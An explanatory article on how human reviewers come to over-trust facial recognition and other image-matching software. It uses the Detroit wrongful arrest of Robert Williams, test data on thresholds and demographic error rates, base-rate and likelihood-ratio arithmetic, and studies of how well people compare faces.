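# How Human Reviewers Come to Treat an AI Match as Conclusive Evidence

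## What a match is and what the human check is for

Police forces, crime laboratories and hospitals use software that compares images and proposes an answer, such as that a face resembles a driver's licence photograph, a fingerprint resembles one on file, or a patch of a scan may be a tumour. A human reviewer then accepts or rejects the proposal. In face and fingerprint work, the proposal is a match, which is only the software's suggestion that two images or prints come from the same person. The reviewer's job is to establish that they do, or decline to.

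In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represented him, describes this in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow from a false facial recognition match. A man in a baseball cap had taken five watches from a Shinola shop in October 2018. Five months later Detroit police sent three stills from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose examiner searched one of them against about 49 million photographs. The fullest account of that search is King (2023), *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, by a biometrics researcher whom Williams's lawyers hired. Two matching programs each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth on one list. The other list did not include him,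 and neither included his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. The examiner picked him, and a second reviewer approved the choice four minutes after receiving it.

People carried out every step that followed. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives Williams's side of the lawsuit, alleges that a detective showed six photographs, including his, to a loss-prevention contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. She chose Williams. A sergeant, the county prosecutor's office and a magistrate approved the warrant in turn. On 9 January officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still up beside his face, and the officers saw that he was not the person in it. The prosecutor's office dropped the charges two weeks later, and Detroit settled the lawsuit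 in June 2024. Yu and Wessler, both of the ACLU, now count fourteen publicly known arrests of this kind in the United States.

### The steps of a search

The probe image is the picture of the unknown person, and somebody has to choose it. Jennifer Coulson, the state police examiner, testified in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023) that she selected one of the three stills and cropped other people out of it. King estimates that the thief's face in the remaining image measured only about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that results were reliable at around 35 pixels between the eyes, given good light, a frontal pose and little covering the face.

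The software then does three things, which National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) assigns to a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds the face, straightens it and resizes it to a small square, often 112 pixels a side. If the face is smaller than the square, the program has to invent the missing pixels by estimating them from their neighbours, so that some of what it goes on to analyse was never in the photograph. The feature extractor, nowadays a neural network, turns the square into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network on pictures of a great many people until two photographs of one person yield similar lists and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. The comparator takes two templates and returns a single number, the similarity score. This last step is usually simple. A common choice is the cosine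 of the angle between the two lists:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the templates. The numerator multiplies them entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. Many programs rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. King stresses that no universal score counts as a match, because every algorithm has its own scale. A score of 0.98 also doesn't mean there is a 98 percent probability that the two pictures show the same person.

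Since the database templates already exist, a search computes one new template and compares it with all the stored ones. NPL (2025), a test report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes the two settings operators usually use to control which results appear: the number of top results to return and a threshold, which is the minimum score for a record to appear. A higher threshold excludes more false matches, which are proposed matches between records of two different people, but it also hides some true matches. The returned records, ranked by score, make up the candidate list.

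Michigan's system in effect ran without a threshold. Each of its two programs returned either 243 candidates or none, so any search that ran produced a full list, whether or not the thief was in the database. All 243 candidates would be wrong if he was not in it, and 242 could still be wrong if he was, an error rate of 99.6 percent in what King calls the best case. The FBI's system, which Coulson's search also queried, returns 50 candidates or none, and this time it returned none. King thinks this was likely because the picture was poor, though nobody recorded the reason.

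A list like that is acceptable as long as someone rejects the wrong candidates. An older report from NIST, the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, describes two ways to set up a search. The identification mode uses a high threshold and returns very short lists. The investigational mode assumes that a team of human examiners will look through perhaps dozens of images. Michigan had chosen the investigational mode, with lists far longer than dozens, and so left its staff to do nearly all the work of telling similar-looking people apart.

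Coulson testified that she compares features one at a time (the corners of the eyes, the parts of the nose, the lips, the ears, the pattern of facial hair) and looks for similarities and differences. She said the right person is usually among the first 25 candidates when the probe image is clear, and that she goes up to about 150 when it is poor. She could not recall how many candidates she compared in this case. She does not use the similarity scores directly beneath the photographs, but she knows that the list runs from most to least similar. She writes up only the comparisons that produce a lead. Her write-up for Williams covered thirteen features, and a hat, hair or the camera angle hid eight of them wholly or partly.

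Her colleague, the second reviewer, received only the lead report, without the candidate lists or the write-up. Coulson had been asking whether anybody among 486 photographs might be the thief, but the second reviewer could ask only whether two pictures looked alike. A program and then an examiner had already selected one of those pictures because it looked like the other.

### One-to-one and one-to-many

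Comparing two given images and searching a database are different tasks, although the same three components do both. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) calls the first verification, or one-to-one matching, as when a phone checks whether the face in front of it is its owner's. The second is identification, or one-to-many matching, which police use when a suspect is unknown.

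In verification, a comparison tests someone's claim, such as "I am the owner", but in a database search nobody has made a claim and the software supplies the name. The resemblance that put Williams under suspicion was therefore also the first evidence against him, and anyone who later compared the same two pictures was looking at the same evidence again. A search also compares the probe with every record, so each of Michigan's programs had some 49 million chances to turn up a lookalike, an innocent person whose record closely resembles the probe.

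Performance can vary enormously with the photographs. The National Academies report that with the leading algorithms of 2023, 99.9 percent of searches in a database of 12 million people's mugshots return the correct entry, but those were standardised pictures of cooperative subjects. Accuracy "falls off sharply" when these conditions aren't met, as in a frame of a man looking down under the brim of a cap.

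### The same sequence in fingerprints and scans

A fingerprint search follows nearly the same steps. The print from the crime scene replaces the probe image. An examiner or a program marks the points where ridges end or fork, and their positions and directions serve as the template. Software scores them against the prints on file and returns a ranked list of candidates. The examiner compares candidates with the crime-scene print and decides whether the same finger made both, different fingers did, or there is too little detail to tell. In many laboratories, a second examiner then verifies an identification. However, a fingerprint examiner's conclusion can be presented in court as evidence of identity, whereas police policies commonly treat a face match as only a lead.

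Software that reads medical scans flags suspicious areas rather than looking for a matching person, and it usually has no database to search. On a mammogram, for instance, the program scores each region for how suspicious it looks and marks those above a threshold. The radiologist looks at the marks, and should look at the rest of the image too, before deciding whether to call the patient back. An unmarked region in effect counts as a finding that nothing is wrong there, and that finding can be wrong as easily as a mark can.

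### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a tumour in the unmarked part of the image. Errors of omission can also occur in face searches, because a thief with no photograph in the database cannot appear on any candidate list, and an investigator who treats the list as the full set of suspects will not look for anyone else.

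Several things in the Williams case look like commission. Coulson knew that one of the two programs had not listed Williams. When asked what she did with that information, she answered "Nothing," and no protocol required her to do anything. The complaint alleges that a detective told the contractor about the facial recognition match before she viewed the six photographs. It also alleges that the police had a licence plate from other thefts they attributed to the same man, and that nothing connected the plate with Williams.

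Still, automation bias may not explain all of this. People may be bad at comparing faces in a picture 43 pixels wide whether or not they have seen a machine's result first, and a detective can investigate a tip from a neighbour just as carelessly as a tip from a computer. One case is not enough to separate these explanations. Doing so requires experiments in which some people see the machine's result and others judge the same material without it.

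### What a check is worth

Suppose the machine's answer is wrong in a share p of cases, and the reviewer rejects a share k of those wrong answers. Call k the catch rate. In N cases there are pN wrong answers, of which the reviewer stops kpN. As a share of all cases, then:

errors that get through = p × (1 − k)

If the machine is wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000 and the reviewer catches three quarters of those errors, 5 wrong answers get through. If the reviewer accepts everything, k, the share of errors caught, is 0 and all 20 get through, just as they would with no reviewer. This is true even if the procedure calls for a human decision and the person who signs is senior and well trained. The reviewer's effect on these errors depends only on k, so an organisation that has never measured k does not know what its reviewers contribute.

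The value of p depends on what counts as the machine's answer. In a mugshot search of the kind the National Academies describe, with the person in the database and a good photograph, the top answer is wrong perhaps once in a thousand times. For a single entry on one of Michigan's lists, p is at least 242/243. A reviewer who rejected 99 percent of the wrong entries on such a list would still pass two or three innocent people. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, made an offhand guess that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96 percent of the time. At that rate, a reviewer who caught 90 percent of the errors would still pass about ten wrong names for every four right ones.

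Each additional reviewer adds a factor to the expression. With two reviewers it becomes p × (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂), where k₂ is the share the second reviewer catches of the errors the first one missed. This can be far lower than the second reviewer's catch rate on errors in general, since whatever misled the first reviewer may also mislead the second. Eight people or offices handled the Williams match before the arrest: the examiner, the second reviewer, the Detroit unit that forwarded the lead without making its own comparison, the detective, the contractor, the sergeant, the prosecutor's office and the magistrate. If each had caught half of the errors that reached them, one wrong match in 256 would have survived. The Williams match could have been that one, but the complaint alleges that neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video, so it is hard to see how either could have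 caught an error in comparing faces.

The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by rejecting answers that were right. Let r be the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. If each of those also ends in a wrong result, the full count is:

total errors = p × (1 − k) + (1 − p) × r

Review lowers the total number of errors only when p × k is larger than (1 − p) × r, which is hard to achieve when the machine is accurate. If a machine is wrong 1 percent of the time (p), and a reviewer catches half of its mistakes (k) but overrules 2 percent of its correct answers (r), total errors rise from 10 per 1,000 cases to about 25. Whether review is still worthwhile depends on the harm each kind of error does. Overruling a correct mark on a mammogram can leave a cancer untreated. Overruling a correct face match loses the police a lead, which they may recover by other means, while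 accepting a false one can put an innocent person in jail.

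## Why a high similarity score is weak evidence of identity

A similarity score measures how alike the templates made from two photographs are. The chance that the photographs show the same person also depends on how many other people's photographs would have scored as high, which varies with the size of the database, whether the person sought is in it, and the quality of the picture. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the scores alone how many of the proposed matches are wrong.

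Many programs display the score as a percentage, which makes it easy to mistake for a probability. Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman whom police wrongly arrested, had scored 93 percent. As his lawyers explain in ACLU of Florida's *Robert Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), this score does not mean there was a 93 percent chance that he was the man in the video.

Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes an ACLU test in which Amazon's Rekognition software matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Each false match scored at least 80 percent, the software's default cutoff. Amazon replied that 80 percent suited finding celebrities on social media and that its documentation recommended 99 percent for police work, but both figures are only points on Amazon's own scale.

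### What a threshold trades away

Two photographs of the same person can score low because people age, turn their heads and grow beards, and two photographs of different people can score high. Because the two ranges of scores overlap, a threshold hides some true matches along with the false ones. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) calls a failure to associate two photographs of one person a false negative. A false positive is when photographs of two different people are wrongly associated.

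The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures this trade-off for Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the program that British police use to search their national database. The testers photographed 401 volunteers from actors' and extras' agencies and the Police Cadets, then searched for them among about 180,000 photographs, nearly all real custody pictures. The volunteer was on file in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

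| Threshold | Person on file: searches per 1,000 that missed them | Person not on file: searches per 1,000 that returned somebody anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

With no threshold, the top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people on file, or 99.9 percent. But without a threshold, every search for somebody who is not on file returns a full list of wrong candidates, as in Michigan.

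The last column gives rates per 1,000 searches. Each search made about 180,000 comparisons, so the rate of 27 at a threshold of 0.80 is roughly one false match in 6.7 million comparisons. The column does not show what share of candidates are wrong. That share depends on how often police search for people who are not on file, which the testers controlled and a police force seldom knows.

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the real database holds about 19 million images, about 100 times as many as the test database, and police run around 25,000 searches a month. If false matches grew in proportion to the number of images, an average search at a threshold of 0.80 for someone not in the database would return nearly three innocent people. This estimate is rough because the test database held equal numbers of images from six demographic groups and the national one does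 not.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold after learning in September 2024 that the software was biased. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent.

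That is a much steeper fall than the test would predict. Among the volunteers, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced true matches by only about seven percentage points. Either most of the leads that police lost were false, or pictures from real investigations score so much lower than the volunteers' pictures that the higher threshold also hid many true matches. The published figures are not enough to tell which. The Home Office and the police chiefs have declined to disclose the present threshold, but the Home Office says it finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is on file. In the test, that rate required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

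### The database calculation

Let N be the number of records in the database and f the chance that a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. Let q be the probability that the offender is on file, and h the probability that the search finds an offender who is. A search then flags N × f innocent people on average and q × h offenders. Over many searches:

share of flagged people who are the offender = qh / (qh + Nf)

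Suppose, for illustration, that a database holds 10 million records and the threshold lets through one false match per million comparisons. A typical search will then flag 10 innocent people. If there is a 50 percent chance that the offender is on file, and the search finds him 90 percent of the time when he is, the expected number of true matches is 0.45. That is about 4 percent of the expected total of 10.45 matches.

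A stricter threshold might let through one false match per 100 million comparisons and find the offender only 80 percent of the time. The search would then flag 0.1 innocent people and 0.4 offenders on average, so about 80 percent of the people flagged would be offenders. But it would miss one in nine of the offenders that the looser threshold would have found.

Even the 80 percent depends on q, which investigators can usually only guess. If the offender is on file in one case out of ten rather than one in two, the share drops to 44 percent with the same software and threshold. If he is not on file, the share is zero however high the scores are, and a single candidate list may not show whether he is on file.

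The formula also explains why some systems do very well. In London, live facial recognition cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. Hardly anybody who walks past a camera is on the list, so q is very low, but a watchlist is also tiny compared with a national database, and f was low enough to compensate. POST's false positive rate of 0.0003 percent implies that roughly one face in 1,600 set off a true alert and one in 330,000 a false one. These results came at a threshold of 0.6, which is not comparable with Cognitec's 0.80.

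### Larger databases contain closer lookalikes

If a person is not in the database, the chance that a search at a fixed threshold returns at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate per comparison and N is the number of records. This assumes the comparisons are independent. With one false match per million comparisons, the chance is about 1 percent for 10,000 records, 63 percent for a million and nearly 100 percent for 10 million.

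A larger database gives the reviewer more wrong candidates, and those candidates are harder to reject. A search returns the most similar faces it can find, and the best match among 10 million strangers will resemble the probe more than the best among 10,000. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) gathers the evidence. Pangelinan and colleagues found that as a database grows, the scores of wrong candidates rise while the scores of true matches stay about the same. Vareto and colleagues tested databases of 1,000 to 64,000 people and found that each doubling in size lowered the share of searches that ranked the right person first by about the same number of percentage points.

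One way to look for evidence beyond the score is to run a second program. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) tests whether several programs rank the same person first, and treats agreement as a sign that the person sought is on file. This method worked better than a score threshold. In one of the test databases, with good photographs and ten programs, it was right in 99.9 percent of searches for people on file and 94.3 percent of searches for people who were not.

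With only two programs, the second figure was 64.8 percent, so in about a third of the searches for absent people, both programs agreed on the same innocent person. Different algorithms evidently rate many of the same strangers as similar, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than that of two independent opinions. Disagreement can still be informative, as it might have been in Michigan, where only one of the two programs listed Robert Williams.

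Identical twins are the extreme case of different people receiving a high similarity score. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included one pair, whose photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person usually do. The software never confused the twins when both were on file, but if only one had been on file, it could have matched the other to that twin's photograph with a high score. The testers left comparisons between the two out of their false positive figures. According to Grother, a NIST scientist, about 0.7 percent of Americans are identical twins.

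### Blur, angle and shadow

The software can compute a template only from the pixels it receives. Blur removes detail, a turned head hides part of the face and changes the apparent proportions of the rest, and a shadow can look like a feature. Developers train the networks to ignore such changes, but this only partly works. A bad picture therefore produces a template that is less similar to the one from the same person's licence photograph, and the true match scores lower.

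The effect of a bad picture depends on the threshold. If the threshold stays the same, the search misses more offenders. In the strict example above, halving the hit rate from 80 to 40 percent cuts the share of correct candidates from 80 to 67 percent. If the operator lowers the threshold to recover the lost matches, f rises and the search returns more innocent candidates. With no threshold, lookalikes move above the true match in the list. Grother has raised the possibility that bad pictures also directly increase the scores of false matches.

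In the experiment with several programs, the researchers heavily degraded the probe images. Two programs then agreed in only 51.9 percent of the searches for people who were on file, compared with 100 percent for the original pictures. Agreement fell further with more programs, to 27.7 percent with ten.

Camera angle alone is less of an obstacle than it used to be. ROC (2024), a vendor, reports that several algorithms matching a frontal mugshot with a side view now rank the right person first about 95 percent of the time in a database of 1.6 million. ROC notes that these were posed photographs. A surveillance image may combine a bad angle with poor light, low resolution and a hat.

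Photographs already on file can be poor quality too. In a review, Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate judged a "sizeable portion" of the custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 unusable for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

Programs that rate image quality are of limited use for warning reviewers that a picture is too poor to match. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, a poor rating did not always predict a failed match. Modern algorithms can succeed with pictures that these programs rate poorly.

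### Accuracy under NIST's conditions

The best algorithms are extremely accurate on good photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of NIST results as of 30 March 2026, the leading algorithm misses one in 500 true matches between two mugshots when the threshold is set to allow one false match per million comparisons. In the 2025 figures the Federation gives for searches of a database of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm returned a wrong person in 0.3 percent of searches for people who were not in the database and missed 0.05 percent of those who were.

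With those numbers, a match would be strong evidence. A false positive in 0.3 percent of searches of 1.6 million comparisons each works out to about one per 530 million comparisons. In the illustrative database of 10 million, where the offender is on file half the time, about 96 percent of the people flagged would be the offender.

The numbers hold for searches of one mugshot against others, all taken face-on in decent light. When the algorithm that did best on mugshots searched visa photographs for a match to a kiosk picture, it missed about one true match in 30 instead of one in 500. The Federation calls this increase fairly typical, and it occurred even though people at a kiosk are trying to have their picture taken. It adds that errors may be many orders of magnitude more common with very poor images than in tightly controlled one-to-one comparisons. Nobody can reliably estimate how much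 more common, because there is no large collection of such images showing people whose identities are known.

Accuracy keeps improving. In August, the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's latest search tests, including one with 12 million identities. It also said it had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry, but the announcement gives no error rates.

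But police do not necessarily have the top-ranked software. The Cognitec version in Britain's national database dates from 2020, and the company has released several updates since (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). When the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, it said it had bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

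### Error rates differ between groups

In the same December publication, searches at a threshold of 0.80 for volunteers who were not on file still returned someone 5.5 percent of the time for Black volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 0.04 percent for white volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the rate was 9.9 percent for women and 0.4 percent for men.

The testers chose 0.80 because the differences between groups are visible at that threshold. At 0.85 the false positive rates were too low for the differences to be statistically significant, and at 0.90 no group had any false positives. But at 0.90 the search found only 87 percent of the Black volunteers who were on file, compared with 91 percent of the white volunteers and 98 percent of the Asian volunteers.

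These percentages are less precise than they look. They come from repeated searches for a few hundred people, 60 of them Black women, and the 9.9 percent figure has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The ratio of 5.5 to 0.04 is even less precise because the rate for white volunteers is close to zero. The testers were still confident that white volunteers had a lower rate than Black and Asian volunteers, but they could not establish a difference between Black and Asian volunteers.

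A false positive puts someone on file at risk, usually someone from the same group as the person in the probe image. How many of these people police investigate also depends on whom police search for. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, 37 percent of the top-ranked wrong candidates were Black women. When the testers reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, that share fell to 9 percent, and white men became the largest group at 29 percent. The testers concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

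Newer software has not removed the problem. For NIST's ten best algorithms in one-to-one comparisons, the Federation puts the average false positive rate for West Africans at about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. Part of the gap may come from differences in cameras or from mislabelled photographs, and the chief scientist of one vendor told the Federation that in practice his company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. But Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that this September's one-to-one results still show demographic gaps.

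In the database formula, a tenfold increase in f lowers the result as much as a tenfold increase in N. If f were ten times higher for searches in one group, the strict example's 80 percent would fall to 29 percent for that group, and a reviewer could not tell from the score.

### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists have a number that is meant to state the strength of evidence. It is the likelihood ratio, which DNA software such as STRmix calculates for mixed or partial samples:

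LR = P(evidence if the suspect left the sample) / P(evidence if an unrelated person left it)

A likelihood ratio of one million means the DNA result is a million times more probable if the suspect left the sample than if an unrelated person did. A similarity score can't be read this way, because it doesn't include how often unrelated people score as high.

People misread likelihood ratios too. A juror who hears "one million" may conclude that there is only one chance in a million that the suspect is innocent. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. It swaps the probability of the evidence, if the suspect is not the source, for the probability that the suspect is not the source, given the evidence. To get to the second, one has to include what was known beforehand:

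odds afterwards = LR × odds beforehand

Suppose that 10 million people could have left a DNA sample and nothing else points to the suspect. Before the DNA result, the odds that the suspect left it are about 1 to 10 million. A likelihood ratio of one million raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to 100 people, the same result would raise the odds to about 10,000 to 1. Even these are not the odds of guilt, since people leave DNA in places for innocent reasons.

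The same equation applies to the face search in the first example. An offender's record passes the threshold 90 percent of the time and a stranger's passes one time in a million, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 900,000. Before the search, any one record had only a 1 in 20 million chance of being the offender's. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.045 to 1, which is the same 4 percent probability as before.

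In principle, a laboratory could convert similarity scores into likelihood ratios. It would need to know how often two images of the same person reach a given score, and how often two images of different people do, in pictures with the same blur, angle and lighting as the one in the case and from a comparable population. Plenty of this data exists for mugshots, but a laboratory would have very little for a face 43 pixels wide under a baseball cap.

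## How well people compare faces without help

People easily recognise friends and relatives in poor photographs, but reviewers compare strangers, which is much harder. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, people judge whether two sharp, face-on photographs show the same person. When they do, the photographs were taken in the same session with different cameras. Untrained people get about 90 percent of the pairs right, as Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) note in *Peepers & Pixels*. The Kent test is similar, but one photograph is a less controlled student ID picture, taken about nine months apart from the other. People average 66 percent on that test, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

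### Lists from a passport database

A candidate list requires several such comparisons at once. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) was the first published test to use lists from a working system. The Australian Passport Office searches its database for applicants' faces to check whether they already hold a passport under another name. The researchers ran such searches with an earlier version of the Cognitec program that British police use, and kept the eight highest-ranked faces of other people. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked of these faces with an older photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the order and did not tell participants how often the applicant would appear.

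In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists, with no time limit per list. They were right on 45.1 percent of the lists for adults in their forties, 41.1 percent for adolescents and young adults, and 39.0 percent for children. The older photographs of the adults were taken almost ten years earlier on average.

These scores are better than guessing among the nine possible answers (eight faces and "not there"), but answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent without picking out an innocent person. The students found some of the applicants but also often picked out innocent people. One of the researchers writes in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (Route Fifty, 2018) that the average person chose the wrong face 40 percent of the time.

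The second experiment compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport officers, who check about 60 such lists a day, and seven specialist facial examiners, who investigate suspected fraud. Everyone had 18 seconds per list. The untrained group scored 47.6 percent, the officers 48.1 percent and the examiners 69.1 percent.

The examiners' advantage was mainly in rejecting lookalikes. When the applicant was not on the list, they were right about 25 percentage points more often than the untrained group. When he was on the list, they found him about 18 points more often because they chose a wrong face less often, but they were just as likely as everyone else to answer "not there".

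Seven examiners are a small sample, and 18 seconds is far less than they would normally take. Half of the lists contained the applicant, which is also unusual. The researchers cite one estimate that only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so an officer at work will almost never see a true match. White and colleagues suggest halving a program's benchmark accuracy to estimate the combined accuracy of program and officer, but this only works for lists like the ones they tested.

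Eight faces is also a short list. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that with lists of 100, both beginners and experienced reviewers picked more wrong faces, found fewer right ones, took longer and felt less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people who had searched without success often ended up guessing. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it can make the reviewer less likely to find him. Both of the Michigan examiner's lists had more than 100 faces.

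### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

Examiners do better with more time. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave professionals three months to compare 20 pairs of photographs with their usual tools, while students took the same test in one sitting. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

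The researchers scored everyone by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Group | Number tested | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Professionals trained for faster comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
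| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Super-recognisers have an unusual natural gift for faces, and most have no training. The differences between the top three groups were not statistically significant. Of the four algorithms also tested, the oldest, from 2015, scored 0.68, the same as the median student. The best, from 2017, scored 0.96, which was higher than the median examiner but lower than 35 percent of examiners.

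The gap between students and algorithms may be partly due to how the researchers chose the pairs. They looked for pairs that students in earlier experiments and algorithms from 2006 had got wrong. This made the test hard for students by design, while the newer algorithms had improved on those from 2006.

A job title is a poor guide to how well any one person compares faces. Each of the three specialist groups included at least one member who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. Individual scores among the Australian passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

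In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave the Australian list test to seven super-recognisers, who scored 76 percent, not significantly different from the examiners' 69 percent. But the two groups reach their answers differently. On another test, super-recognisers did very well after seeing a pair of faces for two seconds, while examiners did no better than students in that time and outperformed them only when given 30 seconds.

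On a professional proficiency test of 20 pairs, the examiners and super-recognisers were similarly accurate, though the examiners spent 8.7 hours on average and the super-recognisers 1.1. But nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident statements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors, and they answered "inconclusive" 9.1 percent of the time, against 0.3 percent for the super-recognisers. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers' ratings cluster at the confident end of the scale. For a police force, a confident false match is the most dangerous mistake a reviewer can make, so two equally accurate reviewers may not be equally safe.

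### Faces with few pixels

Most of these tests used reasonably good photographs, but Merino and colleagues also used very small ones. They showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of mugshots, half of which showed different people. One picture in each pair was sharp, and the researchers shrank the other until the eyes were 5 to 30 pixels apart. To imitate what a search returns, they picked pairs that were difficult for ArcFace, an open-source algorithm. The table gives percentages.

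| Pixels between the eyes | People: all pairs correct | People: different-person pairs correct | People: average certainty | ArcFace: all pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 96.9 |
| 20 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 98.4 |
| 15 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 50.7 | 57.4 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 26.6 |

Accuracy could fall below 50 percent because people could also answer "unsure", which apparently did not count as correct. They were still almost as certain at 10 pixels as at 30, even though their accuracy dropped to about 50 percent. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a picture is good enough to use.

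At 15 to 20 pixels, about the resolution of the picture in the Williams case, untrained people recognised only about 63 percent of the different-person pairs as different. The Michigan examiner's training may have helped her, but the picture she examined had faults besides its low resolution.

ArcFace did far better than people at every size except the smallest. This means that the different-person pairs, though hard, included few false matches by ArcFace's own threshold, which are the mistakes a reviewer is there to catch.

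### Shared errors

An algorithm's false matches are the pairs of different people whose templates are most alike, and faces with similar templates often look similar to humans too. The algorithm and the reviewer therefore tend to make errors on the same pairs.

The Australian study shows signs of this. People made about as many mistakes on lists without the applicant as on lists that included him. The ten-year gap between photographs can't explain the mistakes on lists without him, because those lists had no older photograph of him to recognise. White and colleagues think these mistakes happen because software can find closer lookalikes among millions of passports than a researcher can find by hand in a small collection. People were also slightly less accurate on white faces than on others, at 48.1 against 52.3 percent. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the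 software had more white faces to search for lookalikes. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial algorithms on about nine million comparisons between photographs of different people and sorted the high-scoring pairs into three bands. Pairs in the lowest band would pass a threshold that lets through one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but not one that lets through one in 10,000. Pairs in the highest band would still pass at one in 100,000. From each band, they took the three highest-scoring pairs for each algorithm. 801 untrained people judged nine of these pairs and three same-person pairs, without seeing the algorithm's answer or knowing its accuracy.

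The reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the pairs in the lowest band and 21 percent in the highest, where the machine's mistakes were most convincing. These figures may overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because "not sure" counted as a rejection and three quarters of the pairs showed different people. They recognised only 67 percent of the same-person pairs. The photographs were also all of high quality, and a national database would contain closer lookalikes than a collection of about 2,000 people.

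In the highest band, the share of false matches that people accepted varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. The researchers suggest that buyers test how well people catch an algorithm's errors before choosing it. That seems sensible, but three pairs per algorithm are too few to show which algorithm's errors are easiest to catch.

A catch rate measured on ordinary pairs can be badly misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of all pairs of different people are lookalikes, and that a reviewer rejects 70 percent of the lookalike pairs and 99 percent of the rest. On a test with randomly chosen pairs of different people, the catch rate would be:

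0.01 × 70% + 0.99 × 99% ≈ 98.7%

If the machine makes 100 false matches, all of them lookalikes, 30 would get past the reviewer, though the test suggests only about one would. The catch rate k in the formula for errors that get through, p × (1 − k), therefore has to be measured on the machine's own false matches.

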